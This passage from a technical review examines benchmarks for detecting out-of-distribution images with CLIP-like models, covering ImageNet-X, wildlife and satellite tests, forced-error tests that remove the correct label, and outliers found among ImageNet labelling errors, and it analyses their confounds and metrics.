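ImageNet-OOD matched the style of ImageNet-1K closely, but Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky ran only supervised classifiers on it, and it leaves out animals. The 2025 paper by Noda and colleagues that extended full-spectrum testing to CLIP begins with a simpler test, in which the outliers come from ImageNet-1K itself. Half of the 1,000 classes go on the label list, and photographs of the other half serve as outliers. The paper calls this test ImageNet-X. (An unrelated 2022 dataset with the same name annotates ImageNet pictures with attributes.)

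### Splitting the classes within families

ImageNet's 1,000 classes fall under 558 immediate parent categories in WordNet. Noda and colleagues split the classes under each parent in half, then evened out the totals to get 500 listed and 500 unlisted classes. Each set has 25,000 images, and together they make up the whole validation set. In the paper's example, the dalmatian is listed and the Great Pyrenees is not, the same pair as in the invented example of how MCM accepts close relatives.

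The split removes most covariate shift because ImageNet's makers collected both halves in the same way, by searching the web for class names and having people check the results. The halves should therefore not differ systematically in framing, lighting or image quality. NINCO lacks this control because most of its images come from other collections. Ming and colleagues' ImageNet-10 and ImageNet-20 also share a source, but they are very small and have few close pairs.

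The method does not guarantee that every outlier has a close relative on the list. The 1,000 classes fall under 558 parents, so at least 116 parents have only one class each, and the real number is probably much higher because large families such as dogs contain many classes. A class alone under its parent has no sibling on the other side of the split, so ImageNet-X mixes true siblings with outliers that merely come from the same dataset.

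### How the ranking changes

Five of the nine detectors need no labelled images: MCM, GL-MCM, NegLabel, CLIPN (described below) and EOE, which uses a language model to suggest names for possible outliers. The other four learn from a few labelled images of each listed class. CoOp learns vectors to replace the words "a photo of a". LoCoOp does the same but also treats image backgrounds as outliers during training. NegPrompt and IDPrompt learn additional prompts for outliers. The table gives AUROC, and its last column shows results for a version with altered image styles.

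| Detector | Labelled images per class | Far sets | Hard sets | ImageNet-X | ImageNet-FS-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 0 | 90.5 | 63.7 | 74.3 | 68.8 |
| GL-MCM | 0 | 92.1 | 67.4 | 75.4 | 70.8 |
| NegLabel | 0 | 94.8 | 70.4 | 72.2 | 68.5 |
| EOE | 0 | 93.1 | 67.9 | 77.1 | 71.8 |
| CLIPN | 0 | 93.8 | 82.5 | 77.1 | 69.8 |
| CoOp | 16 | 92.4 | 67.5 | 76.6 | 69.4 |
| LoCoOp | 16 | 93.5 | 67.8 | 73.7 | 68.4 |
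| NegPrompt | 16 | 92.7 | 76.9 | 81.0 | 75.1 |
| IDPrompt | 1 | 90.4 | 60.4 | 67.4 | 62.3 |

The far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, and the hard sets are SSB-hard and NINCO. Noda and colleagues pooled the images in each group instead of averaging over datasets, so SSB-hard supplies 89% of the hard outliers. MCM therefore scores 63.7% here, compared with 68.9% in the near-OOD average that Humblot-Renaux and colleagues reported.

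NegLabel ranks first of the nine detectors on the far sets, 4.3 points ahead of MCM, but eighth on ImageNet-X, 2.2 points behind MCM. LoCoOp drops from third to seventh, and NegPrompt rises from fifth to first.

A rank correlation shows more clearly how much the order changes. It is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. Calculated from the table, it is 0.85 between the far and hard sets, 0.63 between the hard sets and ImageNet-X, and only 0.22 between the far sets and ImageNet-X. So a detector's rank on the far sets barely predicts its rank on ImageNet-X. These correlations are uncertain, though, because they cover only nine detectors, seven of which score within five points of each other on ImageNet-X.

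NegLabel's drop makes sense because it picks negative labels that are unlike the listed names, so it rarely picks a sibling's name. The experiment may also have put it at a disadvantage, because Noda and colleagues reused a published word list. That list was presumably selected against all 1,000 ImageNet names, which would exclude words close to the 500 classes that now serve as outliers. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues selected new words for each label list. Doing so for the 500 listed names would probably not have helped much, since a sibling's name is close to a listed name by construction.

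The change in list length is a more serious confound. The far and hard tests use all 1,000 class names, while ImageNet-X uses 500, and a shorter list makes the task easier. MCM's ten-point rise from the hard sets to ImageNet-X therefore doesn't show that ImageNet-X has easier outliers. Some of the rise may also come from ImageNet-X being less contaminated than SSB-hard. List length can affect the ranking of methods too, since some scores degrade more than others as the list grows. Testing the far sets against the same 500 names would have separated the effect of list length from that of the outliers.

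Rankings are unstable even when the outliers are not siblings. De la Jara and colleagues ran seven detectors with 17 different ID datasets on CLIP, and every detector had an FPR@95 above 80% on at least one dataset. In a smaller comparison of five scores that use no outside vocabulary, the best score depended on the image-text model in 7 of 13 settings. Resampling the images gave the winner a probability above 0.95 in 33 of 39 cases, so near-ties do not explain most of these changes.

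They attribute this to differences between datasets in which part of the similarity profile is useful. On CUB-200, a dataset of bird species, MCM accepted 23% of outliers, compared with 2% for the largest raw cosine. The bird images had high absolute similarity to their class names, which MCM discards. On ImageNet, MCM did better than the raw cosine.

### CLIPN and NegPrompt

Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found that the original CLIP matches images poorly with sentences containing "without" or "not". In *CLIPN for Zero-Shot OOD Detection*, they added a second text encoder trained on sentences such as "a photo without a dog", so that an image can match a class name or its negation. They aimed the method at outliers that lie close to one listed class and far from the rest, such as an unlisted dog breed when the list contains only one dog.

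Training starts from a copy of CLIP's text encoder and leaves the image encoder unchanged. For a photograph of a dog, training lowers the image's match with the false caption "a photo without a dog" and raises its match with the true caption "a photo without a teapot". A second loss pushes each caption's vector away from the vector of its negated version.

The scoring rule that Noda and colleagues used starts from the ordinary softmax probabilities over the listed names. It then splits each class's probability between that class and an extra "none of these" class, according to how well the "no" sentence fits:

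$$p_{\text{none}} = \sum_{c} p_c \, p_c^{\text{no}}$$

Here $p_c$ is the softmax probability of class c, and $p_c^{\text{no}}$ is the probability that the image matches the "no" sentence for c rather than the ordinary one. Suppose CLIP gives an image of a Great Pyrenees a probability of 0.999 for dalmatian, and the "no" encoder gives 0.7 to "a photo without a dalmatian". About 0.70 of the probability then moves to "none of these", which can't happen in MCM because it lacks the "no" encoder.

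CLIPN's 82.5% on the hard sets is 12 points above the next detector that uses no labelled images, but there are reasons not to rely on this figure. On ImageNet-X, CLIPN only ties with EOE. Bitterwolf and colleagues also found listed objects in 41.6% of their SSB-hard sample. If those images scored like ordinary ID images, a perfect detector would get only about 81% on the pooled hard sets. CLIPN scores higher, so it must be giving many images with listed objects unusually low scores. These low scores may be mistakes, but they raise CLIPN's result because the benchmark counts those images as outliers.

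Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tried to include CLIPN in their comparison but could not reproduce its published results. It is also unclear which CLIP model CLIPN used in Noda and colleagues' comparison. They report using OpenAI's CLIP-B/16 for every method, but Wang, Li and colleagues built CLIPN on CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, a public collection of images and captions. A "no" encoder trained alongside one image encoder shouldn't work well with another, so CLIPN may have run on a different image encoder from the other eight detectors, in which case part of its lead would come from the encoder.

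NegPrompt has the best result on ImageNet-X, 3.9 points ahead of CLIPN. It first learns a prompt for the listed classes in 100 passes through the training images, then freezes it and uses ten more passes to learn negative prompts, which represent what each class is not. Because the negative prompts start from the listed classes, they can end up much closer to sibling classes than dictionary words chosen for being distant. This could plausibly explain its lead, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect. NegPrompt also trains on 8,000 labelled photographs, 16 for each of 500 classes, which the zero-shot detectors don't use. The NegPrompt paper did not state the learning rate or batch size, so Noda and colleagues had to choose them.

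### Altered styles on both sides

ImageNet-FS-X adds three kinds of altered pictures to ImageNet-X: photographs re-collected by ImageNet's original procedure (ImageNet-V2), drawings and other renditions (ImageNet-R), and images with noise, blur and similar damage (ImageNet-C). Like other full-spectrum tests, it counts an altered picture of a listed class as ID. Unlike OpenOOD's version, it alters the outliers too, by applying ImageNet-X's class split to the added datasets. A detector therefore can't score well simply by treating an unusual style as a sign of a new class.

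About half of the 50,135 ID images are ordinary photographs, and another 29% are renditions. MCM's AUROC falls from 74.3% to 68.8%, and every other detector's falls by 3.7 to 7.3 points. The detectors' ranking hardly changes, with a rank correlation of 0.90 between ImageNet-X and ImageNet-FS-X. The correlation between the far and hard sets is only a little lower, at 0.85, but the paper presents that as a change in ranking.

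Noda and colleagues conclude that changes of style reduce performance more for detectors trained on a few labelled images. The overall figures barely support this. The average drop is 5.9 points for the four trained detectors and 5.3 for the five others, and CLIPN, which uses no labelled images, has the largest drop. The results for each source dataset support the conclusion better. The detectors without labelled images did about equally well on ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-R, while CoOp and NegPrompt did noticeably worse on ImageNet-R. All nine did worse on damaged images, where AUROC was more than 20% below its value on ordinary photographs.

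Training on labelled photographs also reduced robustness to style changes in tests by Humblot-Renaux and colleagues. When they altered the ID images and used NINCO as the outlier set, zero-shot CLIP lost about nine points of AUROC, a supervised ResNet-18 about 14, and a linear classifier on CLIP's image vectors more than 16.

### Listed objects in the unlisted half

The paper doesn't describe checking the outlier images for objects from the listed classes. It relies on ImageNet's original labels, which give each image one class even when it shows several. For *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) worked with trained annotators to relabel all 50,000 validation images, with help from detection and language models. They found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. A third of the images show objects from more than one ImageNet class, and 3.8% show none.

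These figures allow a rough estimate for ImageNet-X. Some images from the unlisted half also show a second ImageNet class. If that class is equally likely to come from either half, about one outlier in six would contain a listed object, before counting wrong labels. That is well below the 41.6% in SSB-hard but far above the rate in NINCO, whose makers checked every image.

If such images scored like ordinary ID images, correcting for them with the contamination formula would raise MCM's AUROC on ImageNet-X from 74.3% to about 79%. This is probably an upper estimate, as it was for SSB-hard. Contamination could lower GL-MCM's AUROC more than that of the other detectors, since GL-MCM looks for matches in small patches of the image.

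Splitting within families makes some labelling errors worse. Confusing two similar classes is harmless when both are on the list, because a detector should accept the image either way, but it matters when only one is. For example, one validation picture labelled as a Saharan horned viper shows a sidewinder, which a non-expert could hardly tell apart from the viper. Volkov and colleagues also treat ImageNet's "laptop" and "notebook computer" as the same class. If a split lists only one of them, the detector has to accept one and reject the other, which no detector could do reliably.

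The altered datasets also have label errors. Volkov and colleagues estimated the error rate from images on which two strong models, GPT-5.4 and SigLIP 2, gave the same answer, by counting how often that answer contradicted the label. The rate was 11.2% on ImageNet-V2 and 5.0% on ImageNet-R, compared with 4.7% and 3.0% for the same classes in ImageNet-1K after relabelling. The description of ImageNet-FS-X also gives class counts for ImageNet-R that add up to 987, although that dataset covers only 200 classes. The image counts add up correctly to 30,000, so the mistake may be confined to the table.

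### Wildlife cameras and satellite photographs

The third benchmark, Wilds-FS-X, uses two datasets from practical applications. iWildCam contains pictures from automatic wildlife cameras, with 181 animal classes and one class for empty frames. Of the animal classes, 91 are listed, and the other 90 serve as outliers together with the empty frames. FMoW contains satellite images of 62 types of building and land use, with 31 listed. The test images include a shift in conditions, to new camera locations in iWildCam and to different years in FMoW.

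The table gives AUROC and classification accuracy on the listed classes. Accuracy is measured on the images from new locations or years, and the paper reports one accuracy figure for all zero-shot methods.

| Detector | iWildCam AUROC | iWildCam accuracy | FMoW AUROC | FMoW accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCM | 76.4 | 14.7 | 52.8 | 22.6 |
| GL-MCM | 72.5 | 14.7 | 52.9 | 22.6 |
| NegLabel | 78.7 | 14.7 | 53.7 | 22.6 |
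| EOE | 62.7 | 14.7 | 55.5 | 22.6 |
| CLIPN | 61.6 | 14.7 | 55.9 | 22.6 |
| CoOp | 71.4 | 41.4 | 56.4 | 39.5 |
| LoCoOp | 65.5 | 43.1 | 56.0 | 40.3 |
| NegPrompt | 57.6 | 37.5 | 56.3 | 37.9 |
| IDPrompt | 60.2 | 12.4 | 51.4 | 27.6 |

On FMoW, the land-use dataset, all nine detectors score between 51% and 56%, barely better than guessing. The analysis by De la Jara and colleagues suggests that satellite tiles look so unlike most captioned photographs that no class name stands out, even for a listed class. MCM measures how far the best name stands out, so it gets almost no signal. In their test on satellite tiles, the raw strength of the match was more useful, but the outliers were ordinary pictures. It would probably help less on FMoW, where listed and unlisted images are both satellite photographs. Zero-shot CLIP also did poorly on PatternNet's satellite images, but a linear classifier on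 the same image vectors did very well, so FMoW's image vectors may also contain enough information to separate the classes. Noda and colleagues did not test a detector built on such a classifier.

The wildlife ranking has little in common with the one on ImageNet-X (rank correlation −0.43). NegLabel goes from eighth to first and NegPrompt from first to last, but CoOp is fourth on both and IDPrompt is near the bottom of both. MCM's AUROC of 76.4% is surprisingly high for a model that correctly names only about one in seven of the listed animals. The empty frames may explain this, since they contain no animal and should be much easier to reject than an unlisted species. Noda and colleagues do not report how many of the outliers are empty frames, or an AUROC without them.

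They also split the classes of both datasets at random, without grouping them by family. An unlisted species could be nearly identical to a listed one or an entirely different kind of animal, so these tests don't control closeness as ImageNet-X was built to do. The paper describes only one split for each dataset. It averages three training runs for the detectors that learn from labelled images, but this doesn't measure how much the results depend on which species were listed.

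The paper's final finding is that better classification did not always bring better detection. The cleanest comparisons are CoOp with MCM and LoCoOp with GL-MCM, because each pair shares a scoring formula. On iWildCam, CoOp nearly triples the accuracy of zero-shot CLIP, yet its AUROC is five points below MCM's, and LoCoOp's is seven points below GL-MCM's. On FMoW, switching from MCM to CoOp or from GL-MCM to LoCoOp raises accuracy and also raises AUROC by three or four points.

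For supervised classifiers, by contrast, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues cite evidence that detection depends closely on how well the model separates the listed classes. A prompt tuned on 16 images per species may behave differently because it learns only to choose among the 91 listed animals. If it learns to match "gazelle" with slender animals on dry grass, it will label more gazelles correctly but also match an unlisted antelope more closely.

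## Testing CLIP with the correct label removed

ImageNet-X removes 500 class names at once, so some of its outliers have no close relative among the remaining classes. *Open-Set Recognition in the Age of Vision-Language Models* (Miller, Sünderhauf and colleagues, 2024) removed one name at a time. It ran each of the 50,000 ImageNet-1K validation images through the model twice, first with all 1,000 class names and then with the image's own name deleted. Without "dalmatian", the model can only match a photograph of a dalmatian to "Great Pyrenees" or some other wrong name. Every answer in the second run is wrong, so a good detector should give it a low score.

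### The same photographs on both sides

The test has no covariate shift because the same photographs serve as ID images and as outliers. It comes very close to ideal semantic shift as Wang, Vaze and Han define it. All of the deleted class's siblings stay on the label list, so the model can pick a close relative if ImageNet has one.

Only the correct answers from the first run count as ID, and CLIP-B/32, the version in this test, gave 31,023 of them (62.1%). All 50,000 answers from the second run count as errors, so the photographs that CLIP misnamed in the first run appear only on the outlier side.

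One can work out the score of a forced error from the first run. Suppose the correct label has softmax probability $p_1$ and the runner-up has $p_2$. Deleting the correct label removes its term from the denominator, and the runner-up's probability becomes

$$\frac{p_2}{1-p_1}$$

Suppose CLIP gives a photograph a probability of 0.90 for dalmatian, 0.08 for Great Pyrenees and 0.02 for all other labels combined. Removing the dalmatian label rescales the rest to sum to 1, which raises Great Pyrenees to 0.08/0.10, or 0.80. If the leftover 0.10 had been spread evenly over 100 labels, each would get only 0.01. A forced error is therefore confident whenever one sibling class holds most of the leftover probability, even if that probability was small.

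When CLIP has already misclassified an image, removing the correct label leaves its wrong answer unchanged and raises that answer's score slightly. All 18,977 of CLIP's ordinary mistakes, 38% of the images, therefore reappear among the forced errors with scores at least as high as before.

### Precision and the mix of images

Miller and colleagues report AUROC but prefer measures based on precision, the share of accepted answers that are correct. Recall is the share of correct answers that the detector accepts. They tested six image-text models. The table gives results in percent, with the highest softmax probability as the detection score, or the highest sigmoid score for SigLIP. The random-score column gives the share of correct answers among all answers from both runs.

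| Model | Accuracy | AUROC | Precision at 95% recall | Precision of a random score | Recall at 95% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | 62.1 | 79.7 | 46.2 | 38.3 | 3.4 |
| ALIGN | 65.2 | 81.0 | 48.1 | 39.5 | 8.3 |
| CoCa | 63.4 | 79.0 | 46.0 | 38.8 | 3.4 |
| ImageBind | 76.8 | 82.8 | 52.8 | 43.4 | 5.0 |
| SigLIP | 75.7 | 81.0 | 52.1 | 43.1 | 2.2 |
| LanguageBind | 78.5 | 83.9 | 54.7 | 44.0 | 10.5 |

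With a threshold that keeps 95% of CLIP's correct answers, more than half of the accepted answers are wrong. Precision depends on the number of errors in the test, which has 31,023 correct answers and 50,000 forced errors. An uninformative score would give a precision of 31,023/81,023, or about 38%, and CLIP's precision is eight points higher.

The 46.2% precision implies that CLIP accepted about 34,300 forced errors, or 69% of them. With only one unlisted image for every ten correct answers, the same threshold would give a precision of about 93%. The share of forced errors accepted does not depend on this ratio, so it describes the detector better than precision does. Across the six models, that share ranges from 62% for LanguageBind to 71% for CoCa.

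Miller and colleagues chose precision because they also tested object detectors, which find and name several objects in one picture. On 4,952 photographs from COCO, a dataset with 80 object classes, a detector called ViLD produced 1,485,600 forced errors and one called OVR-CNN produced 190,146. ViLD still had the higher AUROC (97.0% against 93.0%), because AUROC ignores the number of errors. At 95% recall, ViLD's precision was 7.5%, against 13.0% for OVR-CNN. This is a good argument for using precision with object detectors, where the number of false alarms is part of the performance. The argument is weaker for classifiers, since the test fixes their number of forced errors at 50,000.

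The mix also affects two of the paper's conclusions:

- Miller and colleagues find that forced errors are harder to catch than ordinary misclassifications. For CLIP, precision at 95% recall is 68.5% when the errors are its own 18,977 mistakes and 46.2% when they are the forced ones. But at that threshold CLIP accepts 71% of its ordinary mistakes and 69% of the forced errors, and the two AUROCs are nearly equal (80.7% and 79.7%). Most of the drop in precision comes from having more errors in the test.
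- They find that more accurate models also handle unlisted classes better. A more accurate model has more correct answers to set against the same 50,000 errors, so its precision would be higher even with a random score. AUROC also tends to rise with accuracy, but only by about four points from CLIP to LanguageBind.

CLIP's AUROC of 79.7% is not comparable to the 74.3% MCM got on ImageNet-X, because Miller and colleagues leave misclassified ID images out of the calculation. Leaving them out also raised the softmax score's AUROC for supervised networks on ImageNet-OOD.

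The softmax score beat the raw cosine for all five models that have both. The raw cosine had an AUROC of 72.2% for CLIP and 81.6% for LanguageBind. The entropy of the softmax probabilities was slightly better than their maximum for four of the five models. Entropy also gave the best figures in the study, with LanguageBind reaching an AUROC of 85.4%, a precision of 58.4% at 95% recall, and a recall of 11.1% at 95% precision.

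### Forced errors that are not errors

The test assumes that the deleted name was the only correct one. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that this requires accurate labels. But Volkov and colleagues found that a third of ImageNet's validation images show objects from more than one ImageNet class. For these images, deleting the original label leaves a correct name on the list. This problem can arise with any second object here, but in ImageNet-X it arises only if the second object's class is in the listed half.

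If the answers for those images scored like correct answers, the contamination formula would limit a perfect detector to an AUROC of about 83%. LanguageBind exceeded that limit, so the assumption is too strong, as it was for SSB-hard. The real effect is smaller but probably not negligible.

Recall at 95% precision is the most fragile of the measures. At CLIP's recall of 3.4%, it keeps about 1,055 correct answers, and 95% precision allows only about 56 errors among the answers kept. The duplicate classes "laptop" and "notebook computer" have 50 validation images each, so removing each image's own label while keeping the other produces up to 100 "errors" that are correct answers, some of them probably very confident. A few such pairs could account for much of the low recall. Miller and colleagues attribute it to overconfidence, but their experiment cannot separate overconfidence from the effect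 of duplicate labels.

### Longer lists and random negatives

Adding names to the list leaves fewer objects unlisted, but Miller and colleagues found that as the list grew, the models classified fewer images correctly and became worse at separating correct answers from forced errors. They added WordNet classes to the 1,000 ImageNet names, choosing classes that share a grandparent with an ImageNet class but not a parent, and repeated the experiment with ten random selections.

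The loss of accuracy is the stronger argument against a very long list, because each added name is another chance to mislabel an image whose correct name is on the list. The experiment is weaker evidence about unlisted objects, because it treated the added names as ordinary classes. Choosing one for a photograph whose own label had been deleted was still an error, whereas an image that best matches a negative label counts as rejected.

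Miller and colleagues tested two kinds of meaningless negatives, unlike the dictionary words that NegLabel selects. Random words were strings of two to eight characters, such as "braxl", passed through the text encoder. Random vectors were drawn directly from a normal distribution with the same mean and spread as the class-name vectors. The table shows the effect of adding 2,500 of each.

| Model | Negatives | Correct answers | Forced errors | Precision at 95% recall |
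|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B/32 | none | 31,023 | 50,000 | 46.2 |
| CLIP-B/32 | random words | 28,657 | 35,092 | 49.8 |
| CLIP-B/32 | random vectors | 29,291 | 40,497 | 47.1 |
| ImageBind | none | 38,405 | 50,000 | 52.8 |
| ImageBind | random words | 34,179 | 22,872 | 66.1 |
| ImageBind | random vectors | 35,954 | 33,349 | 59.0 |
| SigLIP | none | 37,851 | 50,000 | 52.1 |
| SigLIP | random words | 34,507 | 26,110 | 60.2 |
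| SigLIP | random vectors | 10,561 | 2,258 | 83.9 |

Using random words as negatives removed 30% of CLIP's forced errors and 7.6% of its correct answers. A threshold on the softmax score, with no negatives, removed 31% of the forced errors and only 5% of the correct answers, so the random words did slightly worse. Miller and colleagues' analysis of 500 random words helps explain this, since the errors those words removed mostly had low scores already.

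ImageBind did benefit from random words, which removed more than half of its forced errors, including confident ones, but its accuracy fell from 76.8% to 68.4%. Some negatives also worked much better than others. The string "awy" was unusually good at catching ImageBind's errors, though nobody designed it for that, which suggests that a search for good negatives could do better than random choice.

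SigLIP with random vectors has the highest precision in the table, but it is a nearly useless classifier. It assigned most images of every kind to the random vectors, and its accuracy fell to 21.1%. Recall here counts only the correct answers that remain after the negatives are added, so the lost ones do not lower it. With 10,561 correct answers and 2,258 errors left, a random score would have a precision of 82.4%, almost the same as SigLIP's 83.9%.

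### What is unknown to a model trained on the web

CLIP was almost certainly trained on many captioned images of dalmatians, so removing "dalmatian" from the list of candidate labels does not make the breed new to the model. Researchers disagree about whether this matters.

*Zero-Shot Out-of-Distribution Detection Based on the Pre-trained Model CLIP* (Esmaeilpour, Liu and colleagues, 2021) introduced the version of the task in which a detector receives the known class names but no example images. Its detector generated candidate names for what each test image showed, then compared the image with both the candidate and the known names. Most later work also defines the task by the list of known names, including *NegRefine* (2025), a detector that uses negative labels. Miyai and colleagues hold that neither CLIP's pre-training data nor its ability to generalise matters to this definition.

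Miller and colleagues reach the same definition from the history of open-set recognition. Older classifiers could encounter classes they had not been trained on because their training sets were finite. Even models trained on web data still have a similar problem, because they must choose from a finite list of names supplied by the user. *QueryAdapter* (2025), a method for finding objects that match a natural-language request, adopts this argument and treats objects unrelated to the request as the unknowns.

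Other researchers define the term relative to the training data. *Multi-Agent Cooperative Learning for Robust Vision-Language Alignment under OOD Concepts* (2026) uses it only for concepts absent from pre-training. In *OODBench*, Lin, Bai and colleagues (2026) use it for samples whose combination of image and text differs from the training data, and argue that making a model larger does not by itself make such samples familiar. Their benchmark consists of questions about images for chat models, so it does not test detectors of unlisted classes.

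Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models*, accept the usual task but question the benchmarks, because CLIP has already learned about many of the classes used as outliers. They call this problem information leakage and expect it to affect scores in two ways. CLIP may fall back on familiar categories and mistake an outlier for a listed class, which would lower its score. Methods that teach CLIP the meaning of "no" may recognise outliers they already know instead of inferring that something is unlisted, which would raise their scores. They recommend testing on specialised images, such as pathology slides and satellite pictures.

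*ICONIC-444* makes a similar argument about supervised networks, noting that ImageNet-OOD comes from ImageNet-21K, on which many modern networks are pre-trained. To test the effect of pre-training, it compares two copies of ConvNeXt-P, a small convolutional network, one trained from scratch and the other pre-trained on ImageNet. Both learned to recognise seven kinds of almond product photographed on an industrial sorting machine. The table gives the softmax score's AUROC.

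| Outliers | From scratch | Pre-trained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Other foods from the same machine | 73.1 | 87.7 |
| Photographs from ImageNet and three other public datasets | 57.5 | 93.9 |

The gain is largest on the public photographs, as one would expect if leakage inflates scores. But the score also rose by nearly 15 points on the other foods, and ImageNet contains no pictures from that machine. Better general features must explain that gain, and probably some of the gain on the public photographs too. Pre-training did not help every detector. GRAM, which compares statistics from many layers of the network, accepted 40.2% of the far outliers (non-food objects) after pre-training, up from 22.4%.

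On the almond task, CLIP-B/16 with standard prompts classified only 20.3% of the listed products correctly, compared with about 14% for guessing. Rewriting the class descriptions raised this to 34.7%, while a ResNet-18 trained on the almond images reached 95.5%. MCM's AUROC was 43.7% on other foods, 22.9% on the public photographs and 9.6% on synthetic images such as plain colours and noise. All three are below the 50% expected by chance, and the last result means that MCM usually scored a blank or noisy image higher than an almond.

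The class names probably cause much of this. MCM works only when one name stands out, and when all the names describe almonds, no name stands out for a real almond. GalLop, which learns prompts from 16 images per class, classified 78.5% of the products correctly and reached an AUROC of 73.7% on other foods and 87.3% on synthetic images.

The almond result does not measure leakage, because both the listed and the unlisted products are unfamiliar to CLIP, and MCM would perform poorly with seven near-identical names in any case. Pathology slides and satellite pictures have the same drawback. A direct test would train two copies of CLIP, removing a set of classes from one copy's training captions and images, and then use those classes as outliers for both.

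For a working detector, outliers are better defined by the label list than by what CLIP was trained on. A user who lists ten dishes wants a selfie rejected whether or not the training data included selfies. The leakage objection is that a detector's score on familiar outliers may poorly predict how it handles products or species that the web barely covers. Even so, Miller and colleagues' test shows that familiarity helps little when outliers are close relatives of the listed classes. CLIP can correctly name most of the ImageNet photographs, yet it still accepts about two thirds of the forced errors.

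### Testing which concepts a model recognises

*What Remains OOD?* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, October 2026) drops the shared label list and tests which concepts each model can recognise. A concept that falls below a model's threshold is OOD for that model, so the same picture can be OOD for one model but not for another. The paper's benchmark, OODConceptBench, has 560 concept phrases, 80 in each of seven categories: concepts affected by the passage of time, fictional things, cultural blind spots, fine-grained or textured subjects, unusual environments, unusual viewpoints, and pictures whose written text conflicts with what they show.

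The images came from web search and image generation and were filtered with CLIP-B/32. Two filters removed pictures close to ImageNet classes, leaving a full set of 30,752 images. A third filter kept only pictures whose cosine similarity to their own concept was below 0.3031, which gave a hard subset of 14,285.

Each model's threshold comes from 2,000 ordinary images in four datasets: handwritten digits, two collections of small photographs, and pictures of cats and dogs. Each image's score is its highest similarity to any of 553 concept phrases, and the threshold is the value that about 5% of these scores exceed. A model recognises a benchmark image if the image's similarity to its assigned concept is above this threshold.

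Of the 37 models tested, EVA02-L/14 did best, recognising 79.8% of the full set and 59.6% of the hard subset. OpenAI's CLIP-B/16 recognised 66.8% and 37.4%, and the standard SigLIP 2 model 74.3% and 54.4%. Newer models were not always better. The average on the hard subset was 48.4% for models from 2022, 41.1% for 2023 and 52.4% for 2025. The weakest category in the hard subset was fine-grained and textured subjects, where the models averaged 24.6%.

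Every model did worse on the hard subset, but the way Luo and colleagues built it limits what can be concluded from this. They selected pictures with low CLIP-B/32 similarities, so that model's own score on the subset is almost fixed in advance. Its recognition threshold is 0.2949 and the subset stops at 0.3031, so it can recognise only pictures between those two values. It recognised 15.0% of the subset, down from 60.5% of the full set. Three of the five models in the 2021 group are OpenAI versions of CLIP-B/32, which exaggerates the improvement in later years.

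The filtering may also have concentrated mislabeled images in the hard subset. Luo and colleagues removed unusable files by hand but left wrong search results for the filters to handle. An image that does not show its assigned concept will usually have a low similarity to it, so the third filter would keep it. Web-search images make up 47.5% of the full set and 62.3% of the hard subset, which fits this explanation, though generated images may also match their prompts better. Some of the failures on the hard subset could therefore be correct refusals. The subset also depends heavily on the first filter's cut-off. Moving it by up to 5% left anywhere from 4,967 to 16,786 images in the subset.

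More importantly for detection, the benchmark measures whether a model matches a picture to its correct name, but a detector never receives that name. A model could easily recognise a Great Pyrenees when given the breed's name and still accept the same dog as a dalmatian when "dalmatian" is the only label.

A side experiment by Luo and colleagues shows how different recognising a concept is from detecting that it is OOD. They treated a fixed dataset as ID and measured how well a confidence score separated it from the benchmark images. With pictures of cats and dogs as ID, the AUROC was 83.0% for the full set and 83.1% for the hard subset, although recognition differs greatly between the two. With the tiny images of CIFAR-100 as ID, it was about 40% for both. Changing the ID classes and images changed the AUROC by more than 40 points, while swapping well-recognised concepts for poorly recognised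 ones barely affected it.

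## Fi-ImageNet-1k: outliers found among ImageNet's labelling errors

Miller and colleagues made outliers by deleting a photograph's own label from the list. Some of ImageNet's validation images are already outliers, because they were mislabelled and show nothing from the 1,000 classes. Rozumnyi and colleagues gathered 655 of them in Fi-ImageNet-1k. These outliers went through the same collection process as the ID images, so a detector has little chance of telling them apart by style. They should also be difficult to detect, since people had already accepted each one as an example of a listed class.

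### How the wrong labels got in

*From ImageNet to Image Classification* (Tsipras, Santurkar et al., 2020) describes how crowd workers checked the pictures that ImageNet's makers had found through search engines. Each worker saw a grid of pictures with a description of one class and selected the pictures that contained it. The workers did not choose between labels or know what the other classes were. ImageNet has 24 terrier breeds, and a non-expert who sees the description of only one will probably accept a picture of a similar breed, so the check was unlikely to remove look-alikes that the search engines returned.

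WordNet defines a tiger cat as a cat with a striped coat, but in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2024) found many tigers in ImageNet's "tiger cat" class, along with small wild cats from the Americas that could be ocelots, oncillas or margays. The tigers are ID images with the wrong label, because ImageNet has a separate tiger class. It has no ocelot class, so a picture of an ocelot is an outlier even though it has an ImageNet label.

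Rozumnyi and colleagues took their candidates from ReImageNet, the relabelled validation set made by Volkov and colleagues. Seven trained annotators worked through groups of related classes, usually fewer than ten per group, and wrote a working definition of each class from its pictures before labelling them. They could mark an image as showing none of the ImageNet classes, or mark an object as "not sure", which they were told to prefer if they had any doubt.

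Volkov and colleagues counted 1,886 images, out of 50,000, that show no listed object, which is nearly a third of the roughly 6,000 wrong labels. The count depends on the protocol. A 2020 relabelling left about 3,500 images without a label, according to TensorFlow's dataset catalogue, while Hugging Face's *ReImageNet* page lists 4.7%, or about 2,350 images, for one version of the new annotations. The annotators were still checking their work when these figures came out, which probably explains part of the variation.

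### From 2,597 candidates to 655 outliers

Rozumnyi and colleagues started with 2,597 images that ReImageNet had assigned to no class. One of them shows a Denison barb, a small aquarium fish, under the label "electric ray". For each image, the annotators had five kinds of evidence:

- a description from GPT-5.4, which either chose one of the 1,000 names or said that none fitted and gave the most specific name it could;
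- the results of a reverse image search, which could lead to the original source of the picture;
- the original ImageNet label;
- the listed classes that an image-text model ranked closest to the picture;
- the listed classes to which ReImageNet's annotators had often moved other pictures with the same original label.

Before accepting the barb as an outlier, the annotators had to compare it with every class on the two lists of similar classes. Ruling out "electric ray" was not enough, because the barb could still belong to another listed fish class.

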